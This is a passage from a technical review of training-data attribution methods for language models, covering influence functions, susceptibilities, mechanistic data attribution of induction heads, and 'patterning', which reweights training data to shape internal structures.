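which is the inverse Hessian again. The influence function is thus roughly what the trajectory formula gives for a long run on a simple bowl-shaped loss.

In May 2026, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how accurate such estimates are. They left single examples out of single steps, reran the rest of the training, and compared the results with the predictions. The largest correctable error came from the optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version that accounts for this. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual effects:

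| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, because each step moves the weights further, and with the number of steps remaining, because the errors accumulate. Over very short stretches of training, the AdamW version ranked examples almost perfectly, even at high learning rates. But many structures form early in pretraining, when most of the steps remain, so estimates of how early documents affected the finished model are likely to be among the least reliable.

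### Sampling nearby weights

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Instead of a single best setting of the weights, they consider a probability distribution over settings in which each example $i$ has an adjustable weight $\beta_i$, normally 1. Differentiating the average of $f$ over this distribution gives

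$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, f)$$

If the losses on a document and an output tend to rise and fall together under random changes to the model's weights, the document and the output depend on the same parts of the model. Training more heavily on the document would then lower the loss on the output.

For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, with no prior preference among values, the distribution is a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of 1/4. Near 4, the loss on the number 10 falls by about 6 for each unit that $\theta$ rises, so its covariance with $\theta$ is $-6 \times \frac{1}{4} = -1.5$. Reducing the weight of 10 from 1 to 0 should therefore move the estimate by $-1.5$, the same answer as before. Kreer and colleagues show that the two methods agree in general when data is plentiful and the Hessian has an inverse. The covariance also exists when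 the Hessian has no inverse.

Researchers estimate Bayesian influence functions with the sampling procedure used for the local learning coefficient (LLC), including the pull towards the trained weights. This works for any differentiable network, including those with attention layers, and can score every pair of tokens at once. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". EK-FAC still takes less compute when scoring whole passages against many outputs, but its independence assumptions cause errors that no amount of data removes.

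A weakness of the Bayesian method is that its sampling may not cover the distribution properly. Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous way to choose the amount of noise or the strength of the pull. Ji and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in practice with the LLC at a billion parameters.

### Influence that changes during training

Because the Bayesian method works at any checkpoint, researchers can follow a document's influence over time. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* predicts what should happen during a transition. Suppose that the distribution is split between an old solution and a new one, and that the new one has probability $p$. Moving from the old to the new changes the average loss on examples $i$ and $j$ by $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$. The split adds a term to their covariance:

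$$p(1-p)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two solutions are equally likely and less than 0.05 when one has a probability of 95%. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially between the examples that the transition affects most. If the new solution is better for one example and worse for the other, the term is negative, and a document that used to help may start to do harm.

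The researchers tested this on the kind of deep linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, which learns the properties of animals and plants. At first, training on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow", because it is learning to tell animals from plants. Later, training on "dog" makes the network worse on "sparrow", because it is learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced the same pattern. The researchers also removed an example for only a short part of training, which did the most damage when the example's influence was at its peak.

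A language model is much more complicated than this network, but if something similar happens there, a score computed on the finished model could make a document look useless or harmful even though it helped build the structure in question.

### Searching for the same words

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's open OLMo models. Within seconds, it finds long stretches of an answer that appear verbatim in trillions of training tokens and shows the documents that contain them. Influence methods can't search nearly that much text.

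A verbatim match proves that the model could have learned the passage from that document, but not that it did, since it might have produced the same words without the document. Verbatim search also misses paraphrases and translations, and Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to factual questions in Spanish or Portuguese documents. Verbatim search is most useful for tracing quotations and suspected copying, and least useful for tracing procedures.

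### Do attributions predict retraining?

With large models, the effect of leaving out one document is often smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical data. Researchers who test attributions by retraining therefore usually remove or select groups of documents.

The linear datamodelling score, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a common way of doing this. Researchers train a model on each of many random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the data and record an output $f(S_j)$ each time. If the method gives document $i$ a score of $\tau_i$, its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the documents in it. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

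$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\left(\left\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\right\}_{j=1}^m,\ \left\{f(S_j)\right\}_{j=1}^m\right)$$

Kreer and colleagues found that the Bayesian method predicted the results of retraining as well as the best classical methods did, and that its score changed little over a wide range of sampling settings. Because the predictions are sums, a method can't score higher for detecting that two documents are interchangeable.

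Benchmarks such as DATE-LM, published in 2025, test whether attributions are useful in practice. DATE-LM measures how well methods select good training data, find toxic or biased examples, and identify the documents behind a fact. No method performed best on all three tasks, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive.

In the most thorough recent retraining test, reported in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by how much they supported the model's preference for a correct sentence over an incorrect one, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over the same sentence ending in "herself". They set aside all sentences that contained the construction being tested, removed the 60,000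 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained again from the same starting weights.

Removing the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that merely shared vocabulary with the test lowered accuracy less than removing the chosen sentences. Accuracy on other phenomena fell by a median of only 0.3 points when the sentences chosen for one phenomenon were removed.

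Many of the influential sentences had part of the structure the test required. One for the example above was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but no relative clause. Qin and colleagues had shown that statements can determine how a model forms questions, and that a search for similar examples would miss those statements. Dai and colleagues found this kind of indirect evidence without having to guess what it would look like.

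The result supports using influence functions to find a group of sentences that matters, but it doesn't establish that the scores predict the size of an effect. The drops also tended to be largest where the models had barely learned the phenomenon. On one kind of question, accuracy started at only 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a further drop there is weak evidence about grammar. But the extra drop was also large, at 42 points, on sentences with "only", where the models had scored 82%. The validation required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models were roughly a thousandth the size of the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied.

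### Different methods, different documents

If all attribution methods ranked documents in much the same way, one that needs little compute could replace one that needs a lot. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether they do in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (November 2026). They compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, a separate model's text embeddings, and shared words.

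One test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on text embeddings. The full rankings from gradient methods had almost no correlation with those from embedding methods. These patterns varied little between models.

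Schoenegger and Roth suggest that attribution methods can disagree on a full ranking but still agree on which of two documents matters more. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because it fits a separate predictor for each output, and the predictor can reverse the other method's order if that improves accuracy. Accuracy can therefore be high even if two methods rank documents in opposite orders for some outputs.

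Reading the top documents helped explain the differences. Word-based methods often picked up instructions and templates that recurred throughout the data. Methods based on gradients, activations or embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated.

The study involved no retraining on altered data, so it can't determine which family is right. But it suggests that a common shortcut is risky: narrowing down the documents with a method that takes little compute before applying one that takes more. Schoenegger and Roth advise using two methods from the same family for this. In some of their searches, Grosse and colleagues had first selected 10,000 passages by shared words and then ranked them by gradients. They warned that this could hide the most abstract influences, where a passage matters despite sharing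 few words with the output.

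## How is an internal component attributed to training data?

Researchers usually apply influence functions to the log-probability of an answer, but they can also apply them to a measure of how well one attention head performs its function. This estimates how much each training document strengthens or weakens that head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* makes this a general procedure and tests it by retraining.

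### Influence on a single head

The researchers first choose a component and find the period of training in which it forms. For an induction head, they find this period by tracking the prefix-matching score.

They then need a probe, a smooth measure of what the component does. For an induction head, they give the model a repeated block of random tokens and add up how much the head directly raises the score of each token it should copy. For a previous-token head, the probe is the head's average attention to the position just before the current one.

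Finally, the researchers pick out the weights that belong to the component. An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies and how this changes the prediction. They use all four for an induction head, but only the query and key matrices for a previous-token head, because its probe depends only on where the head attends.

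If $f$ is the probe and $C$ is the component's block of weights, the influence of a training sample $z$ is

$$I_C(z) = -\nabla_C f(\theta)^\top H_C^{-1}\,\nabla_C\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

This is the ordinary influence function with derivatives taken only with respect to the weights in $C$. A positive score means that extra training on $z$ should strengthen the component. The restriction makes the Hessian much smaller, and the researchers approximate its inverse with EK-FAC. They treat the query and key matrices as one block, because attention depends on their product, but ignore interactions between that block and the other two matrices.

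Samples selected by a probe that measured only attention did less to speed up the head's development than those selected by the induction probe. A document can apparently help a head copy the right token as well as find it.

### Removing and repeating documents

The researchers trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, and scored the influence of every training sample from the period when the heads formed. For the smallest model's induction head, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, or about a million samples. They then retrained the models, ignoring the gradients from the most influential samples in some runs and inserting extra copies of those samples in others. These changes usually affected a tenth of the samples or fewer.

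Removing the influential samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Previous-token heads gave similar results. However, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether or not the data was changed. In the notation for origins, removing the influential samples made the formation time $T(D')$ later than $T(D)$, but still finite.

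Many of the top samples looked like junk. They included XML files that repeat the same tags, LaTeX, computer code, database records and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". But the researchers' comparison with equally repetitive text had shown that repetition alone doesn't explain the ranking. Developers who filter out text like the top samples as noise may therefore unintentionally slow the formation of induction heads.

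In the 14-million-parameter model, samples selected for one induction head also influenced the other induction heads, roughly ten times as much as they influenced most heads of other kinds. The ranking therefore seems to identify text that supports induction in general rather than one particular head. In the 160-million-parameter model, the same sort of intervention weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. Measuring a single head could therefore exaggerate how much the model as a whole had lost.

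The changes to the data also affected in-context learning, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50. The loss fell more between these points in models with stronger induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* presents this as direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, but the researchers intervened on the data, not the heads. Repetitive text could strengthen induction heads and, separately, other mechanisms that use context. The researchers acknowledge that there may be hidden common causes.

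### No special document and no special moment

Although the heads appeared abruptly, the influential samples were spread evenly over the period in which they formed, not concentrated in a batch with unusually useful text. In the 14-million-parameter model, the researchers replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in training. These replacements worked too, and consistently better than random ones. When the researchers ignored a random 95% of all the samples in the period, the head's score still rose noticeably.

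The experiments by Aoyama and colleagues help to explain this last result. In those experiments, whether the heads formed depended on the frequency and reliability of repeats, which are about the same in a random 5% of the data as in the whole. Using only 5% also shrinks the batch from 1,024 samples per step to about 51. According to their timing formula, the smaller batch should need about three times as many steps, rather than twenty times as many. This estimate is rough because the formula describes whole training runs, whereas samples were removed during only part of one.

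Influence was still unequal, with the top 10% of the samples with positive scores contributing up to half of the total positive influence. The researchers conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation, and that influential samples shorten the process because each one contributes more.

The documents at the top of a ranked list contain unusually high concentrations of the relevant regularity, but the head can form without them. The list is therefore most useful as a clue to what the regularity is, and is easy to misread as a list of the head's sources.

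### Generating text from the pattern

If the important thing is a pattern, new text with the same pattern should work as well. The researchers took the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model and had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, extract their underlying templates. This produced about 900 templates. The language model then wrote a program for each template that could generate new examples, and the researchers inserted these into the training data:

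| Model size | Induction score without synthetic text | With synthetic text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

These scores come from the end of the formation period. In the earlier experiments, the heads eventually reached similar scores whatever the researchers did to the data, so the increases here probably reflect faster formation rather than permanently stronger heads. The added text didn't noticeably affect general language modelling or recall of facts.

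Templates extracted with the help of the 160-million-parameter model raised that model's score by only 2.6%, much less than templates from the smallest model did. The researchers take the success of the small model's templates as evidence that the same patterns matter at every model size. That may be true, but the gap also suggests that the results depend on which templates the language model extracted. In the smallest model, synthetic text worked better than real influential text up to 50,000 samples but worse at 100,000, perhaps because 900 templates don't provide enough variety.

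### What the ranking leaves out

Because the formula uses only the component's own weights, it misses indirect effects. For example, a document that strengthens only the previous-token head could be important for induction and still get a low score for the induction head. The researchers considered adding up influence along the whole path, but say this would mix the effects on the two heads. A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one. Missed indirect effects are likely to be a bigger problem in circuits with many parts.

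The researchers also scored training samples for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top samples looked more abstract, and included search phrases built on a common template and tables that paired months with numbers. In Pythia, the top samples for one sparse autoencoder feature that responds to LaTeX contained LaTeX. These results are plausible, but the researchers did not retrain any model to check them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the approach to learned behaviour such as refusal.

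### Measuring a response to different data

Writing a probe requires knowing what a component does. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that doesn't require this. It measures how each component responds to a slight change in the mixture of training data. The paper calls this response a susceptibility, after the physical quantity that describes how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field.

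Suppose that a share $h$ of the training data comes from some other source, such as legal text or computer code. Let $\phi_C$ be the change in the model's overall loss when only the weights of component $C$ move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes as $h$ increases from zero:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\ L'-L\right)$$

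The angle brackets mean an average over the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weight settings. $L$ is the loss on the ordinary data, $L'$ is the loss on the new data, and $n\beta$ controls how tightly the distribution concentrates on settings with low loss.

The first expression is about data that the model has not trained on, while the second requires only the distribution for the original data. They agree because mixing in a little new data raises the posterior probability of settings that do better on the new data than on the old. The average of $\phi_C$ then rises if those settings tend to have a high $\phi_C$, and falls if they tend to have a low one. The covariance measures this tendency, and it has a minus sign because a low loss makes a setting more probable.

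For example, suppose there are only two settings, both equally probable, and $n\beta = 1$. Setting A has $\phi_C = 0$ and a loss on the new data that is 1 higher than on the old. Setting B has $\phi_C = 2$ and a loss that is 1 lower. The covariance is −1, so the susceptibility is 1, and making 10% of the data new should raise the average of $\phi_C$ by about 0.1. Calculating the new probabilities directly gives about 45% for A and 55% for B, which raises the average from 1 to 1.0997. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies susceptibilities to models that score other models' answers, describes this reasoning as a form of linear response theory. Physicists use the theory to predict how a system will respond to a weak disturbance from how it fluctuates when undisturbed.

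To estimate the covariance, Baker and colleagues use the sampling procedure for the local learning coefficient (LLC). They sample once with all the weights free to move, and once for each head with only that head's weights free. They can also calculate a susceptibility for a single token $y$ in a context $x$:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right)$$

Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one prediction. The susceptibility for a body of text is the average over its tokens.

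A negative value means that changes to the head that damage the model overall tend to damage this prediction more than average, which suggests that the head helps to make it. Baker and colleagues call this expression, and they interpret a positive value as suppression, meaning that the head works against the prediction. But the formula compares each token's loss with the average loss, so a positive value may mean only that the head helps with this token less than with most others.

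Replacing $\phi_C$ with the loss on a test example in the formula gives the Bayesian influence function. A susceptibility is also approximately the rate at which a head's LLC changes as the data change, which links susceptibilities to the theory of how data affect a solution's complexity.

### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues collected these values in a response matrix, with a row for each token in its context and a column for each attention head. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the rows vary. Each direction gives a weight to every head and a score to every token, so it links a group of heads to a kind of text.

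The model was the two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters in which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had already identified the induction circuit. The first direction, in which all the heads had similar weights, explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. This direction separated word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets from spaces and the beginnings of words, which suggests that finding word boundaries affects the whole model.

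In both layers, the second direction separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. The circuit here includes the previous-token heads, the induction heads and a head that attends to the current token. In the text, the same direction separated induction patterns from word endings. Three more models, trained from other random starting points, gave the same result. There are 128 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so a match in both layers of four models is very unlikely to be chance. The third direction was less clear, but it gave large weights to closing brackets and to several heads that help match them.

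The calculation recovered a known circuit without any information about what the heads do, which is impressive. But the second direction explained only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and Baker and colleagues could recognise it partly because they knew which heads to look for. They don't expect such a simple analysis to be enough for larger models, which have learned more complicated patterns.

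The result also doesn't establish that induction patterns produced the circuit, because a susceptibility, like the refined LLC, measures only which text a head matters for in the trained model. For this circuit, the retraining experiments by Aoyama and colleagues provide the causal evidence.

### Watching the responses develop

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues followed the same model's susceptibilities through training. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The researchers plotted the tokens with UMAP, which turns each token's list of values into a point in two or three dimensions and tries to keep similar lists close together. They coloured the points by token type.

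Early in training, the points formed a long, thin shape with the colours mixed up. By the end, the colours lay in bands, and Wang and colleagues call the shape a "rainbow serpent". It grew thicker between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit was developing, because induction patterns moved away from other tokens. Over this period, the second direction's share of the variation among induction patterns rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

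The picture also revealed a new structure, a group of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that separated from the rest and later formed a fin on the serpent's back. These tokens came after other spaces, and the further out a token lay, the more spaces preceded it on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to count spaces, perhaps with many heads working together. The arrangement doesn't prove this, because a long run of spaces may simply make another space easier to predict. Nobody has yet worked out the mechanism.

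Four models trained from different starting points produced similar shapes, even though different heads did the same jobs. This suggests the shape depends mainly on the data and the network's design. Part of the shape may depend on the tokeniser, which often represents spaces as separate tokens. UMAP can distort distances, so Wang and colleagues relied only on large-scale features they could check against the original values.

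### Hundreds of patterns

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a model with about 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text and connected each token to those with the most similar values. They found 510 clusters of tokens with many connections to each other and few to other tokens.

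The clusters often reflected how the text used a token. An asterisk that meant multiplication was in a different cluster from one that marked italics. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed the subject of a sentence. Other clusters contained different parts of HTML tags. Gordon and colleagues used a language model to label the clusters and then reviewed the labels themselves. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

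They also offer a theory of why clusters form. It uses singular value decomposition, the technique that Saxe and colleagues used for the properties of animals and plants, to divide the probabilities of the next token into patterns. One pattern in a simple artificial example separates sentences followed by a capitalised word from those followed by a new line. The susceptibility of a token is then

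$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{\chi}$$

where $\alpha$ is a pattern in contexts and $\beta$ is a pattern in what follows them. The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ describes how far the pair of patterns accounts for this token and depends only on the data. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ describes how the model's heads respond to the pair, and $\bar{\chi}$ makes the average zero. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their susceptibilities should be similar.

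This account helps explain how patterns in text could appear as clusters. However, no one knows the true next-token probabilities of natural text, so Gordon and colleagues could not calculate the patterns and check that each cluster corresponds to one. Instead, they inferred the patterns by reading the clusters.

As another check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, and 259 of the 510 (50.8%) had a match. The autoencoders came from Pythia-70M, a model five times as large, because none were available for the smaller model. Autoencoders also usually represent a token with several features, while each token could belong to only one cluster. They therefore warn against reading much into the exact figure.

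The clusters from the small model also stayed together in larger Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when Gordon and colleagues looked for clusters in the larger models directly, they found fewer, only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the method seems to miss more of them as models grow.

### How the two methods compare

| | Mechanistic data attribution | Susceptibilities |
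|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A way to measure what the component does | A list of components |
| Result | A ranking of training samples | Each component's response to each token |
| Main approximation | A simplified Hessian | Random sampling near the trained weights |
| Reported cost | 80 GPU-hours for an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters | About $5,000 for all 384 heads at one checkpoint of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters |
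| Main evidence | Retraining models with up to 160 million parameters | Agreement with known circuits and features |

The two costs aren't directly comparable, because mechanistic data attribution covers one component and a large set of samples, whereas susceptibilities cover every head at once, at about $13 per head in this example. Most of the information about other heads is unnecessary for finding which documents strengthened a particular induction head, but it is the main reason to use susceptibilities when one doesn't yet know which heads are interesting.

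Mechanistic data attribution needs an approximate inverse of the Hessian, which still takes a lot of compute for large models (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, 2026). Susceptibilities instead need good samples, and Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood. They expected no serious obstacle to using the method on models with 10 billion parameters, but Ji and colleagues later found that the usual sampling procedure for the LLC moved the weights of Pythia-1B much too far.

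Like ordinary influence functions, both methods estimate how a small change to the data would affect an existing model, not what would have happened if a pattern had been absent from the beginning. The evidence that changing the data has the predicted effect is much stronger for mechanistic data attribution, but it covers only two kinds of head that researchers already understood. Researchers have used susceptibilities to find a wider range of patterns, including some that no one was looking for. In principle, they could combine the two methods by replacing $\phi_C$ with the probe for an induction head, which would avoid the Hessian. They can also invert susceptibilities to look for data that would produce a chosen change in structure.

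### Do the predicted responses happen?

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction by retraining. Their 15-million-parameter transformer learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. The density of occupied squares varied between grids. The researchers calculated susceptibilities to this density and isolated the contribution from squares that had to be occupied for a path to exist.

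The result suggested that the model would learn to make paths more easily from sparse grids. They then trained new models on different mixtures, and the models did learn faster when the mixture had a larger share of sparse grids and more slowly when it had a larger share of dense ones. Simpler measurements based on the loss and its gradients did not predict this as clearly. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can guide the choice of data, but less direct evidence about attributing components, because the measured quantity was the loss of the whole model.

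A second experiment did look at components. A transformer learned to predict the movement of particles in a box, and Hitchcock and colleagues measured how its attention heads responded to data with more forceful collisions. Early in training, such data would have raised the expected loss. Later the susceptibility changed sign, just as the model was rapidly getting better at predicting collisions. The susceptibility for the whole model did not change sign, so the measurement had to be restricted to the heads to detect this. They did not retrain the model to test this result or systematically study how the sampling settings affected their measurements.

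Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, objects that the susceptibility framework does not test whether a response is reproducible when training actually continues. Baker and colleagues found the same induction circuit in four models, which shows that similar models give similar measurements. It does not show whether one checkpoint would respond the same way each time training continued from it, which is what Truong wants to know.

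Truong tested this with a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Truong tripled the normal weight decay for 200 training steps and compared the result with an otherwise identical run. Repeating this with different random batches showed how much of the response depended on the checkpoint and how much on chance. After 500 steps, the checkpoint accounted for 93% of the variation that remained after removing differences between whole runs. This fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000.

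Truong's experiment suggests that even an accurate estimate of a checkpoint's immediate response could poorly predict what happens later in a particular run. It doesn't show that susceptibilities are unreliable, because it changed the optimiser's settings rather than the data and did not measure susceptibilities. To test whether susceptibilities have this problem, researchers could continue training from the same checkpoint several times on slightly altered data and compare the changes in each head with the predicted ones.

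## Can data be chosen so that a wanted structure forms?

If a pattern in the data causes a structure, changing the pattern should change the structure, and someone who understands the link should be able to predict how. Predicting the change before retraining is a stricter test of a claimed origin than explaining an existing structure, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet state the general problem as finding the change to the training data that will produce a wanted change inside a model.

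### Inverting the response

The method starts from susceptibilities, which measure how much some property of a component responds to a small shift in the data. Collect them in a matrix $\chi$, with a row for each component and a column for each data pattern. If the data shift slightly towards each pattern by the amounts in $dh$, the components' properties change by

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

apart from a constant factor. Patterning starts with a target for $d\mu$ and solves for $dh$. There are usually far more data patterns than components, so $\chi$ has no ordinary inverse, and Wang and Murfet use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$:

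$$dh_{\text{opt}} = \chi^\dagger\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

If several shifts would produce the target, this gives the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. If no shift would produce it exactly, this gives the smallest, by the same measure, of the shifts whose response comes closest to the target.

For example, take an induction head and a head that matches brackets, and three data patterns: repeated word pairs, computer code and tables. With invented numbers, let

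$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Repeated pairs affect only the induction head, tables affect only the bracket head, and code affects both. The aim is to raise the induction head's value by 1 and leave the bracket head alone. If the three shifts are $a$, $b$ and $c$, this requires

$$a + b = 1, \qquad b + c = 0$$

Any $b$ works, as long as $a = 1-b$ and $c = -b$. The sum of squares is $(1-b)^2 + 2b^2$, which is smallest at $b = 1/3$. The solution is therefore to add 2/3 of a unit of repeated pairs and 1/3 of a unit of code, and to remove 1/3 of a unit of tables to cancel the code's effect on the bracket head. Adding one unit of repeated pairs alone would also work, but its sum of squares is 1 instead of 2/3.

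### Targets that no reweighting can reach

Now suppose that the bracket head responds to every pattern exactly twice as strongly as the induction head:

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every shift that moves the induction head by $x$ moves the bracket head by $2x$, so no shift can move the induction head alone. The pseudoinverse still returns a shift that minimises $(1-x)^2 + (2x)^2$. This gives $x = 1/5$, so the induction head moves by 0.2 and the bracket head by 0.4. Anyone who applied the formula without checking the predicted response would miss that the side effect is twice as large as the intended effect.

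A target is unreachable if, for this model, no small shift among the chosen patterns would change the components in the wanted way. Other kinds of text, or a much larger shift, might still produce the structure.

When a target is only just reachable, a small measurement error can cause a large side effect. If the rows are $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0.01)$, moving the first head by 1 without moving the second requires $c = -100$. If the true value of the last entry is 0.02, this shift moves the second head by $1 - 2 = -1$ instead of 0, so an error of 0.01 produces a side effect as large as the intended effect.

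Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, describe the problem in general terms. Singular value decomposition splits $\chi$ into separate links, each between a pattern in the data and a group of components, with a strength $\sigma$. The pseudoinverse divides by $\sigma$, so it magnifies errors most in the weakest links. They recommend replacing $1/\sigma$ with $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor falls from 100 to 0.99 for a link of strength 0.01, but only from 1 to 0.99 for a link of strength 1. The drawback is that the intervention is no longer designed to hit the target exactly.

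### Reweighting the induction tokens

The first experiment used the two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer in which Baker and colleagues had recovered the induction circuit from susceptibilities. The second main direction in that model links the circuit to induction patterns in text. When the target lies along a single direction like this, applying the formula simply means reweighting the data along the matching data pattern.

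Wang and Murfet took enough text for about 4,000 training steps and scored each token by its position along this direction. They then trained new models on several passes through the same text, for up to about 20,000 steps. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly tied to induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each weight. With a weight of 0, a model still receives the second "the cat" as input but learns nothing from predicting "cat" there.

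With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than usual and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the normal weight had one or sometimes two induction heads, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, removing influential samples only delayed the formation of the heads. The results probably differ because that study usually removed a tenth of the samples or fewer, which left plenty of repetition in the rest, while Wang and Murfet removed the training signal from strong induction patterns throughout the data. Wang and Murfet's runs lasted until well after the circuit would normally have formed, so the effect was more than a short delay.

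The intervention was not very precise, since a weight of 0 also changed how the heads responded to word parts, numbers and opening brackets. In the runs the researchers compared, the model with the normal weight had the lowest loss on ordinary text, so stronger induction heads didn't make a better model overall.

As Elliott and Murfet point out, the formula gave only the direction of the change, and the researchers chose its size separately. The experiment therefore tests whether susceptibilities identify the right tokens, but not whether they predict how much the heads will change. The experiment also required a finished model that already had the circuit. Someone who knew what induction heads do could probably have found many of the same tokens by searching for repeated word pairs.

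Wang and Murfet also changed the data by hand to test the "spacing fin", the group of spaces and line breaks that stands out in plots of this model's susceptibilities. They shortened every run of spaces in the training text to a single space and retrained. The fin lost its shape, even when they plotted the new model's responses to the original text. This is good evidence that long runs of spaces produced it.

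They then tried to grow a similar fin by replacing about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50. A new fin appeared, but this is weaker evidence because they plotted it on the altered text, and the original model might have arranged such long runs in a similar way.

### Choosing between nesting and counting

The second experiment returned to the parentheses task. Nesting and counting both fit the training data there, so singular learning theory predicts that training will favour whichever rule has the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). To promote nesting, one should therefore look for data that raise the LLC of counting relative to that of nesting. If the two rules' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in size, the formula reduces to

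$$dh_x \propto \chi_x^{\text{count}} - \chi_x^{\text{nest}}$$

for each training string $x$. A string gets more weight if it raises the LLC of counting more than that of nesting.

Wang and Murfet measured these values for 1,024 strings, and compared the three models that leaned most towards nesting with the three that leaned most towards counting. They picked out two kinds of string:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct strings followed by two extra closing parentheses, such as "(())))". More of them should raise the LLC of nesting and so favour counting.
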